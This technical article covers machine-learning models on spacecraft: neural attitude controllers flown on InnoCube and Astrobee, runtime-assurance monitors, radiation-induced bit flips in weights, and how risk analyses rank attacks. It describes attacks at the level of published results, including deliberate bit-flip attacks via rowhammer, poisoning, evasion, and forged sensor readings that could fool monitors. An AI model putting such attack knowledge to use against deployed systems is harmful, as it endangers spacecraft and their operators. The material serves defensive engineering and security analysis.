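A plausibility check tests whether a model's output is physically possible. For example, if a model predicts the change in a lander's velocity every 0.1 seconds, and the lander can't accelerate at more than 50 m/s², no prediction should exceed 5 m/s. This limit would catch every failed version of the velocity predictor, but not a version that is wrong by 0.05 m/s each time. If the guidance software adds up the predictions, that error grows to 30 m/s within a minute. Comparing the running total with an independent sensor would reveal the error much sooner.

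The check on the crater classifier could rely on craters not vanishing between frames. If the classifier finds several craters in one frame and none in the next, while the camera still covers the same ground, the lander should treat the second result as unreliable. This would catch noise that begins partway through the descent. If the noise is there from the first frame, the check needs other evidence, such as a map of expected craters.

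cFS has an app called Limit Checker, which monitors telemetry and can run a stored script when a value crosses a threshold. It would suit the velocity check, but it is vulnerable to the same malware as the model. Another app could restart it, and Thummala and colleagues point out that an attacker could change thresholds held in memory.

Industrial plants avoid this problem with safety instrumented systems. Ellis and colleagues explain that these have their own sensors and control logic and can, for example, close a valve if the pressure leaves its safe range. On a spacecraft, a small separate processor with its own sensor could do the same job. It would add mass and cost, but malware on the main computer could not easily switch it off.

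The fallback also has to work when the check rejects a model's output. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-25374* (2025), an entry in a Spanish database of software flaws, describes a weakness in one version of cFS that can prevent any external application from starting. A simpler fallback controller that starts only after an alarm might therefore never run. Designers can avoid this by keeping the controller running alongside the model.

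## Neural networks that steer spacecraft in orbit

In 2025, two teams used neural networks to steer real machines in orbit, whereas the velocity predictor and the crater classifier did not steer anything, even in simulation. The University of Würzburg's network turned a small satellite called InnoCube, and the US Naval Research Laboratory's flew Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that moves around inside the International Space Station. Both networks completed nearly all their manoeuvres, but neither team reports testing its network against an attacker or a deliberately false sensor reading.

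### Closed-loop control

In closed-loop control, each action affects the measurements that determine the next one. Software uses sensor measurements of the spacecraft's motion to estimate its state, such as its orientation and rotation rate. The controller compares this estimate with the target and computes a command, which the actuators carry out. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats, once a second on InnoCube. InnoCube's main actuators are reaction wheels, motor-driven flywheels that turn the satellite one way by accelerating in the opposite direction.

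Feedback corrects many errors, but it can amplify them if the response is too strong or too late. In early attempts to track the Moon, Lupu and colleagues' satellite swung from side to side. The camera software held up to four images in a queue, so commands were based on old images. The team had also accidentally set the gain, the strength of the response, to 2, so commands called for turns twice as large as necessary.

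A simplified version shows the effect of gain and delay together. Let e<sub>n</sub> be the Moon's distance from the centre of image n, k the gain, and suppose each command relies on the image before the latest one:

e<sub>n+1</sub> = e<sub>n</sub> − k · e<sub>n−1</sub>

| Gain k | Moon's offset in successive images (pixels) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10, 10, −10, −30, −10, 50 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 |
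| 0.5 | 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5 |

The swings grow with a gain of 2, continue with 1 and die out with 0.5. In orbit, the average error over the first three minutes was 177 pixels on a run with a gain of 1. It was 7 pixels on the next run, for which the team had lowered the gain to 0.5 and switched off a smoothing filter that added delay. The image model had the same weights in both runs, so testing its accuracy on stored images would not have revealed the problem. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) criticises spacecraft testing for often relying on prerecorded data and recommends closed-loop tests at every stage.

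### Learning by trial and error

Both 2025 teams used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for their results. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected total reward:

E[ Σ γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>t</sub> ]

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) sets γ to 0.95 for InnoCube's wheels. With one step per second, a reward a minute away counts for about 5% of an immediate one, so training favours quick turns over long-term planning.

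The reward has to cover everything the designers care about. The reward for InnoCube's first network penalised rotation, but the team set no limit on the rotation rate during training. When the operators later imposed a maximum of 20° per second, the team retrained the network with a stronger penalty for rotation and added one for exceeding 10° per second. They also penalised abrupt changes in the wheel commands so that the network would not learn to collect rewards by switching the wheels violently back and forth.

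The final round of training took a billion steps, equivalent to about 32 years of flight, so it had to happen in simulation. Any difference between the simulation and the real spacecraft is a distribution shift, which engineers call the simulation-to-reality gap. The usual remedy is to vary the simulated conditions so that the real ones fall within their range. For example, Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's resistance to rotation by ±15% and added sensor noise based on measurements in a vacuum chamber.

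Ground tests can find some of the remaining differences. Hobbs and colleagues developed a network that chooses pointing directions for a small satellite. They tested it thousands of times in a simple simulation, ten times on the flight processor, and eight times with attitude-control hardware as well. The processor tests revealed a mistake in calculating the commands and showed that the commands came too quickly for the satellite to settle between them.

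### InnoCube

InnoCube weighs 4.2 kg and has been in orbit since January 2025. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 units and fits in a 105 KB file. It takes in 39 numbers, which describe the satellite's last two states and the previous command, and outputs a torque for each of three reaction wheels.

In the first test, on 30 October 2025, the network brought the satellite to its target attitude in 114 seconds and held it within 1° on every axis for the remaining 276 seconds. The team then uploaded the retrained version and ran two series of turns in December. A turn succeeded if the error on each axis fell below 1° and stayed there for at least 15 seconds.

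| Series | Learned controller | Satellite's standard controller |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn repeated | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Different starting attitudes | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The standard controller sets the torque from the attitude error and the rotation rate, each multiplied by a fixed gain. It was a weak baseline because engineers had hand-tuned it for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17°. With the limit relaxed to 2°, it succeeded in every turn. The team describes it as a reference, and the results provide little evidence that the network would beat a conventional controller tuned for the same task.

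The six repeated turns through 120° took an average of 69 seconds in orbit, compared with 37 in simulation. The real wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, and they responded badly at low speeds. The simulation included neither fault, but the network handled both without further training.

The errors below 1° are relative to InnoCube's own estimate of its attitude and do not show where it actually pointed. The satellite has no star tracker, so for these tests its software started from an assumed attitude and added up the gyroscope's measurements of rotation. Each experiment lasted at most 15 minutes, and the team has yet to test a network that uses magnetic actuators to slow the wheels when they build up too much speed.

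### Astrobee

Astrobee measures about 30 cm on each side and uses electric fans to move through the cabin air. Its network controls both position and orientation. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) trained the network on 10,000 simulated robots at once. The training had 22 levels, starting with a fixed target half a metre away and gradually varying the target and the robot's mass.

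In the simulator used to train it, the network that later flew came within 0.1 m and 20° of its target in 92% of trials and failed in about one in twelve. A network trained without the graded levels succeeded in less than 10%. A third network, trained with larger variations in mass, reached 95%. Stewart and colleagues believe it would have worked on the Station too, but they had no time to try it.

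*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the flight on 27 May 2025. In about seven minutes, the robot undocked, turned 20° each way, moved half a metre and tried to dock. The first attempt failed. When the position error exceeded a preset limit, the software switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator started a second attempt, and the robot docked.

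The team could not determine the cause but suspects an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. The switch to the standard controller worked, but that controller relies on the same estimate and might not have coped with a larger error. With one failure in eight manoeuvres, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from below 1% to about 53%, which is too wide to say much about reliability.

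Astrobee's network was less precise than the standard controller in simulation and on the ground, where the robot drifted sideways and rotated more, but its movements stayed within tolerance. Chapin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet verify the network as formally as a conventional controller and leave that to future research.

### How a sensor error becomes motion

Suppose a gyroscope's reading is always too high by an amount b, called its bias:

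measured rate = true rate + b

A controller that holds the measured rate at zero keeps the true rate at −b, so after a time t the spacecraft has turned through an angle of −b · t. A bias of 0.01° per second turns it 0.6° in a minute and 36° in an hour. If nothing else measures attitude, the telemetry shows the spacecraft pointing steadily at its target.

InnoCube's gyroscope had a much larger bias on one axis, which the team estimated at about 0.76° per second and corrected. Without the correction, a controller holding that reading at zero would have turned the satellite by 46° in a minute. Djebko and colleagues call their accuracy figures conservative because the data include noise and any remaining bias. That description may be fair for the quality of control, but not for how accurately the satellite pointed, because the remaining bias turns the satellite without adding to the reported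 error. In training, they allowed for a typical bias of about 0.1° per second on the worst axis, which would turn the satellite by 7° during a 74-second hold. The actual bias may have been much smaller after calibration.

A conventional controller would drift by the same amount as a neural one. Adding a second source of attitude information, such as a star tracker, corrects the drift in both by letting the software estimate the gyroscope's bias and subtract it. An attacker who can forge both sets of readings can still make either controller turn the spacecraft in any direction they choose.

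### What a learned controller adds

Engineers can calculate how a simple conventional controller will respond to a bad reading. Near its target, InnoCube's standard controller multiplies the rotation rate by a published gain, so an error of 0.01° per second in that rate changes the torque by 0.0026 mN·m, or about 0.13% of the wheels' maximum. The neural network's response to the same error depends on all its other inputs, so engineers would have to calculate it separately for each state.

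A network may also respond in untested ways to inputs outside the range of its training. *Learning-Based Adaptive MPC for Magnetorquer-Only Satellite Attitude Control* (2026) describes a controller that uses a learned model of a planet's magnetic field. In a simulated orbit around Uranus, the controller scored 19% with the field model it had learned beforehand and 80% after the model adapted to the new field. However, false sensor readings can poison a model that learns in flight.

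Conventional controllers have limits too. Astrobee's standard controller oscillated in a simulation that removed 7 kg of the robot's 9 kg mass. But engineers can often calculate such limits in advance, while they usually have to find a neural network's limits by testing.

An attacker could also look for small changes in a network's readings that produce a large change in its command. The mathematics is the same as for an evasion attack on an image, but the attacker has far fewer inputs to change. In a linear model, a crafted change has nearly 900 times the effect of random noise for a CloudScout tile, but only about 6 times for InnoCube's 39 inputs. Small networks that work from a few measurements are therefore probably much harder to fool this way than networks that work from images. The estimate is rough because a network can respond much more steeply in some states than in others.

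Feedback also gives some protection. Based on InnoCube's published figures, a single wrong command at the torque limit would change the satellite's rotation rate by about 0.8° per second on two axes and 3.5° per second on the third. The controller could correct this once it received accurate readings, so an attacker would have to keep altering them. An attacker who can alter them freely does not need crafted changes, because an ordinary bias would make any controller issue wrong commands. Crafted changes are most useful when other checks would reject a large false reading.

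The closest spacecraft experiment is the simulated approach to Jason-1, where altered images made the chaser miss its stopping point. It doesn't show how a learned controller would respond to altered measurements, because the network estimated the target's pose and a simple guidance program steered the chaser. Hobbs and colleagues searched automatically for conditions in which their controller performs badly. Engineers could search for harmful false readings in the same way, which would be a stronger test than the random noise in InnoCube's training.

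### Runtime assurance

Since testing cannot cover every state, designers can place a monitor between the network and the actuators. This method, called runtime assurance, checks each command and switches to a simpler, verified controller if the command would make the spacecraft unsafe. It protects against bad commands whatever their cause, such as an unfamiliar state, an attack on the network or a corrupted weight.

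Let S be the set of safe states and x′ the state that the network's next command would produce. The monitor allows the command only if

B(x′, t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0

where B(x′, t) is the predicted state after the backup controller has been in charge for a time t, starting from x′. The spacecraft must therefore be safe after the command and still be recoverable. In practice, the monitor predicts a limited time ahead, up to a state that engineers know the backup can maintain.

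Hobbs and colleagues' satellite had to keep a sensor at least 45° away from the Sun. Suppose that after the next command the sensor will be θ degrees from the Sun and turning towards it at ω degrees per second, and that the backup can slow the turn by a degrees per second every second. The satellite will turn another ω²/(2a) degrees before it stops, so the condition becomes

θ − ω²/(2a) ≥ 45°

Suppose a satellite is turning its sensor toward a forbidden zone that extends 45° from its centre. If the satellite is turning at 2° per second and can slow down by 0.1° per second every second, it needs 20° to stop. The monitor allows the neural network's command if it would bring the sensor to 66° from the centre, because the satellite could still stop at 46°. If the command would bring the sensor to 64°, the satellite could not stop until 44°, inside the zone. The backup therefore has to take over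 at 64°, although the sensor is still 19° outside the zone.

A monitor can also adjust the network's command instead of replacing it. It selects the allowed command closest to the one the network proposed, which interferes less with the mission and can enforce several limits at once. This requires access to the low-level commands. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a monitor that receives only target directions tends to intervene too early and cannot directly enforce torque limits.

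On their flight, the network kept the sensor away from the Sun, but to do so it stopped meeting its pointing target after about 1,250 seconds. The team also ran the flight data through a separate program that predicts the network's performance from its internal activity. The predicted performance began to decline at about 900 seconds. Nearly six minutes' warning would be useful, but this is a single case, and the program predicted a sensible compromise rather than a malfunction. Hobbs and colleagues leave a full analysis of the runtime assurance system to a later paper.

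The two 2025 tests used simpler protection. Astrobee's software switched controllers only after the position error had passed its limit, without predicting whether the robot could still recover. InnoCube had a "Safety Cage", a separate module that switched off the active controller if the wheels or the satellite turned too fast. Its limits on wheel speed restricted the satellite's rotation whatever the network did. From rest, wheels at those limits could turn the satellite at about 12° per second on two axes and 24° per second on the third.

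The Safety Cage never had to intervene. If it had, the satellite would have lost all attitude control. That is acceptable for InnoCube because its solar panels produce enough power even while it tumbles, but a spacecraft approaching within a few metres of another satellite would need a backup that can steer.

Even a perfect backup depends on the monitor's sensors. Ellis and colleagues make this point about industrial safety systems, which work correctly only if their sensors, control logic and actuators all work. In the Sun example, a gyroscope bias of 0.01° per second could put the attitude estimate out by 10° after 17 minutes. The monitor would then allow a command that it calculates will leave the sensor 66° from the Sun, although the true angle will be 56°. If the backup took over after that, the sensor would stop 36° from the Sun, 9° inside the forbidden zone. InnoCube's Safety Cage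 would not detect the drift, because it is 2,000 times slower than the rotation limit.

Designers can add a margin for sensor error, but an attacker can forge an error that exceeds it. An independent Sun sensor is a better check on this rule, because it measures the angle directly and does not accumulate the gyroscope's errors. InnoCube carries Sun sensors, but the team did not use them in these experiments.

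## Radiation and bit errors in a model's weights

InnoCube's network is a 105 KB file, or about 840,000 bits, and radiation in orbit can flip any of them. Most flips do no visible harm, but a single flip in the wrong place can ruin a network without crashing the computer, and an attacker who chooses which bits to flip needs very few to do this.

### How a particle changes a bit

A memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 as a voltage. A charged particle passing through the chip knocks electrons loose, and if the cell's transistors collect enough of this charge, the cell switches to the other value. This is called a single-event upset. It does not damage the cell, which keeps the wrong value until something overwrites it. A similar strike in the chip's computing circuits causes a brief false pulse, which matters only if the chip stores the result during the pulse.

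Smaller transistors need less charge to switch, but they are harder for particles to hit. Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-NEureka*, explain that errors per chip still rise because modern chips contain many more cells. They put the rate in low Earth orbit at about 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> upsets per bit per day. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) uses 10<sup>−6</sup>, 2,000 times higher. For CloudScout's 2.1 MB of weights, the first rate means one flipped bit every four months and the second means 17 a day. Rates depend heavily on the chip, the orbit and solar activity, so a mission needs measurements for its own memory. In an extreme solar event, the rate in geostationary orbit can briefly reach 10<sup>−2</sup>, or one bit in a hundred per day.

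### Why the position of the bit matters

Training programs commonly store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit s gives the sign, eight bits form the exponent E, and 23 bits form the mantissa M:

w = (−1)<sup>s</sup> · 2<sup>E − 127</sup> · (1 + M / 2<sup>23</sup>)

For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, E is 126 and M is 0. A single flip can have very different effects:

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
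|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10<sup>−20</sup> |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |

Most weights lie between −1 and 1, so their highest exponent bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 2<sup>128</sup>. About one random flip in 32 hits that bit. Flips in other bits usually do little harm, because the network adds up so many products that one slightly wrong weight, or one that has shrunk to almost nothing, rarely changes the output.

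Networks on small devices often use 8-bit signed integers instead, which take up a quarter of the memory. The bits b<sub>7</sub> to b<sub>0</sub> stand for

−128b<sub>7</sub> + 64b<sub>6</sub> + 32b<sub>5</sub> + … + b<sub>0</sub>

As an 8-bit signed integer, 5 is stored as 00000101. If the top bit flips, it becomes 10000101, which is −123. If the lowest bit flips, it becomes 4. The integer is multiplied by a scale factor to get the actual weight. With a factor of 0.01, the worst flip changes this weight from 0.05 to −1.23, which may matter but is far smaller than the roughly 10<sup>38</sup> that a flip can produce in a 32-bit floating-point weight. Integer weights therefore limit the effect of a bit flip as well as saving memory.

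### What researchers had tested by 2024

Lange, Fontana and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Space*, reviewed 63 papers from 2018 to 2023 on models for use on board satellites. Seven tested their models in orbit, 30 used space-related hardware, such as the Myriad 2, on the ground, and 26 used only software. Twenty-nine of the 63 papers never mentioned radiation, and only three evaluated a way to make models more robust.

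The tests in orbit had no radiation-free comparison, so they could show that a model worked but not how many errors radiation had caused. The few irradiation tests measured the chip rather than the model. One team irradiated a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, for six hours and saw its power consumption jump after five, but did not measure the effect on the model. The review excludes papers that could not be accessed and, by its own account, misses at least one detailed beam test.

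Lange and colleagues also ran their own software test, with 19,800 single-bit flips in the weights of three cloud-detection networks. Most had a negligible effect. Exponent flips did the most damage, especially in the first and last layers. Sign flips did much less damage, and only in the first layers, while mantissa flips sometimes improved the results. These averages don't show how bad the worst flip can be, since only one of the eight exponent bits makes a small weight enormous when flipped.

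Testing was still patchy a year later. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) reviews 47 papers on neural networks run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange by changing a configuration memory. Only 15 of the papers discuss radiation. This gap is serious because a flipped bit in the configuration memory can change the circuit itself, and training a network to tolerate wrong weights does not repair the circuit.

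### Crashes and silent errors

Researchers study radiation-induced bit errors by putting a chip in a particle beam or injecting faults into a simulation. Beam tests reproduce the physical process but rarely reveal which bit flipped, whereas researchers can follow each fault in a simulation. A simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions, however, and *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) points out that some studies use error models that nobody has checked against real data.

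Tedeschi and colleagues simulated an accelerator (a circuit specialised for neural networks) and injected 100,000 faults per scenario, one per run. Without protection, 6.5–7.6% of the faults caused an error in one layer's output, and most of the rest had no effect. Fewer faults would change a whole network's final answer. Faults in the accelerator's controller mostly caused wrong results rather than hangs. For example, a corrupted counter could make the circuit skip part of the calculation and finish early.

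*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports silent errors on real hardware. The team put a small commercial computer in a proton beam while it repeatedly classified ten test images, in blocks of 100. Of the nine failures they recorded, seven stopped the program, and the team recovered by steps ranging from restarting one process to cycling the power. The other two produced wrong answers while the program kept running.

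In the longer of these, the network classified 61 images correctly and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten images showed a bird. The program kept returning answers every 23–24 milliseconds, and the system log contained no related error. The memory test before the block and the power readings around it were also normal. A cloud filter that got stuck on "cloudy" in this way would discard every image while its telemetry looked healthy.

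The team could not identify the cause. A corrupted constant in the last layer, a stuck calculation circuit or instructions that skipped some layers could each explain it. The sequence ended when the computer reloaded the model on schedule, but the next block failed to complete, so it is unclear whether reloading fixed the fault. The test may also have undercounted silent errors, because the team lacked records of the answers for 30 of the 92 blocks. Of those 30, 29 were at the two higher beam energies, where both silent failures occurred.

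Memon and colleagues also summarise earlier neutron tests. Agiakatsikas and co-authors recorded 89 crashes and 46 wrong classifications in 5,985 runs, so about a third of the serious failures were silent. In another 2,886 runs, the output numbers changed but the classification did not. Sabogal and co-authors tested a system with error-correcting memory and found 25 wrong outputs and only one hang in 75,527 runs. The teams counted errors differently, so these results do not give a general rate, but they do show that a watchdog, which restarts a computer when it stops responding, would miss a substantial share of the failures.

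### Deliberate bit flips

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compares random bit flips with chosen ones, mainly in ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights total 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it from about 70% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among the 1,000 possible answers. At the higher of the two upset rates above, radiation would flip about 94 of this network's bits a day and probably do far less harm than those 13 chosen flips.

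The attack works much like an evasion attack, except that it uses the gradient of the loss to find the most damaging bits to flip in the weights instead of the most damaging changes to an image. It therefore requires white-box access and a small sample of suitable images, but not the training data. The attacker also needs a way to flip the chosen bits. Rakin and colleagues only simulated the flips, assuming that an attacker could use rowhammer, the memory fault that *DeepSteal* exploits to read weights.

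Later work showed that this is harder than it sounds, because the attacker can flip only certain memory cells, each in a particular direction, and has to know which ones (*DeepHammer*, 2020). *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) found just eight such bits on an Nvidia workstation graphics processor and none on two other processor models. Even so, flipping the highest exponent bit of a single 16-bit floating-point weight cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80% to under 0.1%. Flips in the mantissa lowered the tested networks' accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

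This attack works only if the attacker can run a program on the same graphics processor and error correction is switched off. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that error correction stopped earlier attacks on graphics processors, but its own attack targets processors with error correction. None of these experiments used space hardware. A satellite that runs applications from several developers comes closest to the required conditions.

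### Mistaking one cause for the other

Operators who find a changed weight will probably suspect radiation first, since flipped bits are routine in orbit. Lange and colleagues cite a data recorder on the OrbView-2 satellite that had more than 200 bit flips a day. A flipped bit doesn't show what caused it, and the usual remedy, reloading the model, erases the evidence. An attacker could also wait for a solar storm, when operators expect errors.

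Investigators can also mistake radiation damage for sabotage. A single bit flip that ruins a network looks deliberate, but about one in 32 random flips in 32-bit weights hits the highest exponent bit, where a flip can do that much damage.

Several flips together are more informative than one. If five bits flipped at random in 8-bit weights, all five would be top bits only about once in 33,000 cases. Radiation should also cause errors throughout the computer's memory, not only in the model. To make these comparisons, operators need to save the corrupted weights, or at least a list of the differences, before reloading.

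### Comparing the protections

| Protection | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One flipped bit per stored word; usually detects two | Larger clusters of flips; calculation errors | Extra memory and some speed |
| Periodic reloading | Any number of flips in the weights | Wrong answers before the next reload | A clean copy and a short interruption |
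| Range limits on activations | Extremely large values | Wrong values within the normal range | Little computation, plus measurements before launch |
| Triple redundancy | Errors in one of three copies | Errors that all three share | At least three times the circuit area |

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with each word of data. Tedeschi and colleagues use seven for every 32 bits of data. On the graphics processor that Lin and colleagues attacked, error correction takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%. This overhead seems reasonable for a safety-critical model.

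The memory also needs scrubbing, which means regularly reading every word and writing back the corrected value before a second flip can hit the same word. If CloudScout's weights were in such memory and suffered 10<sup>−6</sup> upsets per bit per day, the chance of two flips in one word within a month would be about 30% without scrubbing and about 1% with daily scrubbing. These figures assume independent flips, but one particle can upset several neighbouring cells.

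Reloading the weights from an intact stored copy removes all accumulated errors. How often this is necessary depends on the network. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* estimates that, at the same upset rate, the prediction error of its fault-tolerant design would take 1.7 years to grow by 5% in one case and 6.0 years in another. However, the protection makes the error 11.8% larger from the start, so for some missions it may be better to reload an ordinary network more often.

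Activations are the values that one layer passes to the next. Engineers set range limits by recording the normal activations before launch and programming the network to cap anything larger. If a layer's values normally stay below 10 and a flipped exponent bit produces 10<sup>38</sup>, the next layer receives 10. Capping takes little computation and prevents the worst failures, but the capped value is still wrong. The limits also offer little protection against an attacker who picks bit flips that keep the activations within them.

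Triple redundancy runs the same calculation on three circuits and uses the majority result. Tedeschi and colleagues use it only for their accelerator's small controller. They split the rest of the existing circuits into two halves that do the same work, compare the results and repeat the calculation if they differ. This reduced the share of injected faults that caused wrong results to 0.20–0.25%. This mode nearly halves the speed, but operators can switch it on for collision avoidance and off for sorting images.

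Both halves receive the same weights, so the comparison cannot reveal a weight that was already wrong in memory. Triple redundancy has the same limitation if the three circuits share one stored copy of the weights. Redundant circuits, like signed model files, can therefore supplement error-correcting memory but not replace it.

None of these measures directly checks whether the network still gives the right answers. Memon and colleagues suggest regularly running inputs with known answers, which would have exposed the stuck "bird" output at the next check, but they did not test this. Lin and colleagues say other researchers have used bit flips to plant backdoors. Running known inputs would probably miss a backdoor, as other tests would, so finding one would require comparing the weights in memory with the operators' own copy.

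## How risk analyses rank the attacks

No mission can defend a learned model equally well against every attack described so far, so engineers need some idea of which to expect. Two published analyses rank or sort the risks for space systems. Shigol and colleagues scored attacks numerically and ranked poisoning first. Weber and Franke matched risks to the people likely to cause them and named insiders most often. Both analyses rely heavily on judgement, because there is no confirmed attack on a learned component of a space system in the public record.

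### How FRAME produces a score

The assessment by Shigol and colleagues, published in February 2026, adapts *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a general method for rating attacks on learned models. *FRAME* is meant for engineers who know their own system well but not the research on attacks.

The engineers describe their system and choose one kind of attacker, such as an employee or an outsider. ChatGPT rewrites a standard questionnaire to suit the system. Some questions cover what the model does and what data it uses. Others require a rating from 0 to 1, such as how easily this attacker could alter the model's input or how much harm a wrong output would do. Software then compares the answers with what each attack requires, looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published experiments, and ranks the attacks by score.

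For satellites, Shigol and colleagues added space research to the collection of published attacks. They also added questions about the model's location, the orbit and the operator, with a weight for how feasible each answer makes an attack:

| Location | Weight | Orbit | Weight | Operator | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User segment | 1.0 | Low | 1.0 | Private or research | 0.8 |
| Ground segment | 0.7 | Medium | 0.8 | Commercial | 0.5 |
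| Payload | 0.4 | Geostationary | 0.7 | Government | 0.2 |
| Bus | 0.1 | | | | |

Their reasons are sensible. User equipment has exposed interfaces, low-orbit satellites often use off-the-shelf parts, and private operators have smaller security budgets. A 2026 survey of 170 French space companies gives the last point some support. In Journal du Net's *Cybersécurité : les inquiétantes vulnérabilités du secteur spatial français* (2026), Antoine Hautin, a vice-president of one of the organisations behind the survey, attributes most of the weaknesses to start-ups rather than large established firms. But the survey can't show that a private operator should get four times the weight of a government one, and Shigol and colleagues describe all these numbers as heuristic.

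### The scores for five uses

The method was applied to five machine-learning systems. One chooses radio frequencies in low orbit to avoid jamming. Two control the beams and frequencies of communications satellites. The fourth runs on the ground and looks for interference in satellite signals, and the fifth monitors telemetry for faults.

One type of model poisoning ranked among the top five attacks in four of the five uses, with a mean score of 8.42. In this type, the attacker has black-box access, sees only the model's decisions, and wants a particular wrong output. A similar type of evasion ranked in the top five in two uses, with a mean score of 7.99.

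Shigol and colleagues conclude that the greatest risk comes from integrity attacks, which make a model's output wrong. They consider availability attacks, which slow a model down or disable it, a problem mainly for systems that must respond in real time. They rank privacy attacks, which copy the model or reveal its training data, as secondary. Their average scores support only part of this:

| Use | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
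|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-jamming | 6.97 | 6.45 | – |
| Beamforming | 9.03 | 8.64 | 8.73 |
| Frequency allocation | 8.93 | – | – |
| Traffic monitoring | 8.34 | – | 8.41 |
| Telemetry fault detection | 7.23 | 6.26 | 6.36 |

A dash means that no attack of that kind reached the top five for that use.

Anti-jamming and telemetry-based fault detection are "especially vulnerable" according to the paper's abstract, but they have the lowest scores. Even their highest average, 7.23, is below the lowest average for any other use, 8.34. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. An operator using the abstract to decide which system to protect first would choose differently from one using the scores, and the scores better reflect what the method produced.

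Privacy attacks also rank higher than the conclusion suggests. They scored slightly above availability attacks in the two uses where both types were scored, and slightly above integrity attacks in traffic monitoring. But no privacy attack reached the top five for anti-jamming or frequency allocation.

The gap between 8.42 and 7.99 means little because an attack's average depends heavily on which uses it appeared in. The integrity averages for beamforming and anti-jamming, for example, differ by about two points. The paper covers only the top five attacks for each use, so readers can't compare poisoning and evasion across all five uses.

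### How much depends on the weights

To address the objection that their weights are guesses, Shigol and colleagues tried several alternatives, including weights of 0.4 and 0.9 for geostationary orbit. The scores changed, but integrity attacks such as poisoning ranked first every time. They take this as support for the weights they chose.

This test may have had only one possible result. The paper's examples change only the orbit weights, and the paper doesn't say how a weight enters the final score. If the weight multiplies the score of every attack on a satellite equally, it can't change their order. Suppose two attacks score 9 and 8 before weighting. With a weight of 0.7 they score 6.3 and 5.6, and with 0.4 they score 3.6 and 3.2, so the first ranks higher either way. Varying the damage ratings or the success rates would have been a harder test.

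The published scores don't follow the weights closely. A beamforming model in the payload of a geostationary satellite scores higher than a traffic monitor on the ground, even though it should be harder to attack based on location and orbit alone. The damage ratings or success rates presumably outweigh the difference. The text puts the frequency-allocation system in the payload, but the chart labels it ground-based, which would change its location weight from 0.4 to 0.7.

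A more serious problem is that the location weight describes where a model runs, but poisoning happens where developers train it. A model on the bus gets the lowest weight, 0.1, although its developers usually train it on the ground and send its updates from there. The anti-jamming system, for example, learns on the ground before it is installed on a satellite. If the weight applies to poisoning as well as evasion, the method underrates the attack it ranks first. If it also applies to model theft, the method underrates that too, since most copies of the file are on the ground.

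The success rates also have a weakness, because they come from published experiments and researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work. The rates depend on the conditions of each experiment too. For example, Shrestha and colleagues' patterns for hiding vehicles were far more effective when made for a single image, so a risk score could depend heavily on which result the analysis uses.

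Shigol and colleagues worked from published studies of the five systems and didn't attack any of them. They report that anti-jamming models are still experimental and that no learned beam-hopping system has flown. They don't say which attacker they assumed or who answered the questionnaire. The scores are therefore best read as structured expert opinion about systems that mostly don't exist yet. They can help a design team find attacks it has overlooked, but the method isn't precise enough to justify the decimal places. The researchers propose to calibrate the weights with expert surveys.

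### Who the attackers might be

Weber and Franke, who work for the space company Telespazio Germany, did not calculate scores. They listed 16 risks in the training, operation and development of learned models and named the most likely sources of each. Their eight sources come mostly from a French government method for risk analysis, but they added human error and environmental factors, since data can also be lost or corrupted without an attacker. Counting how often each source appears gives this order:

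| Source | Risks out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Compromised insiders | 11 |
| Professional hackers | 8 |
| State-sponsored actors | 7 |
| Competitors | 6 |
| Human error | 6 |
| Organised crime | 5 |
| Terrorists | 3 |
| Environmental factors | 3 |

They name only insiders as a source of two of the risks: poisoned mission data, and manipulated inputs that lead to wrong plans or manoeuvres. They reason that attackers take the easiest route. An outsider could break into an archive of mission data and alter it, but recruiting someone who already has access is probably easier.

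This argument is strongest for data that stay inside the organisation. For forged sensor signals, Weber and Franke don't list insiders, because the equipment is cheap enough for terrorists, competitors and organised crime. If developers start from a model trained elsewhere, they also have to consider hackers, states and competitors who might have tampered with it.

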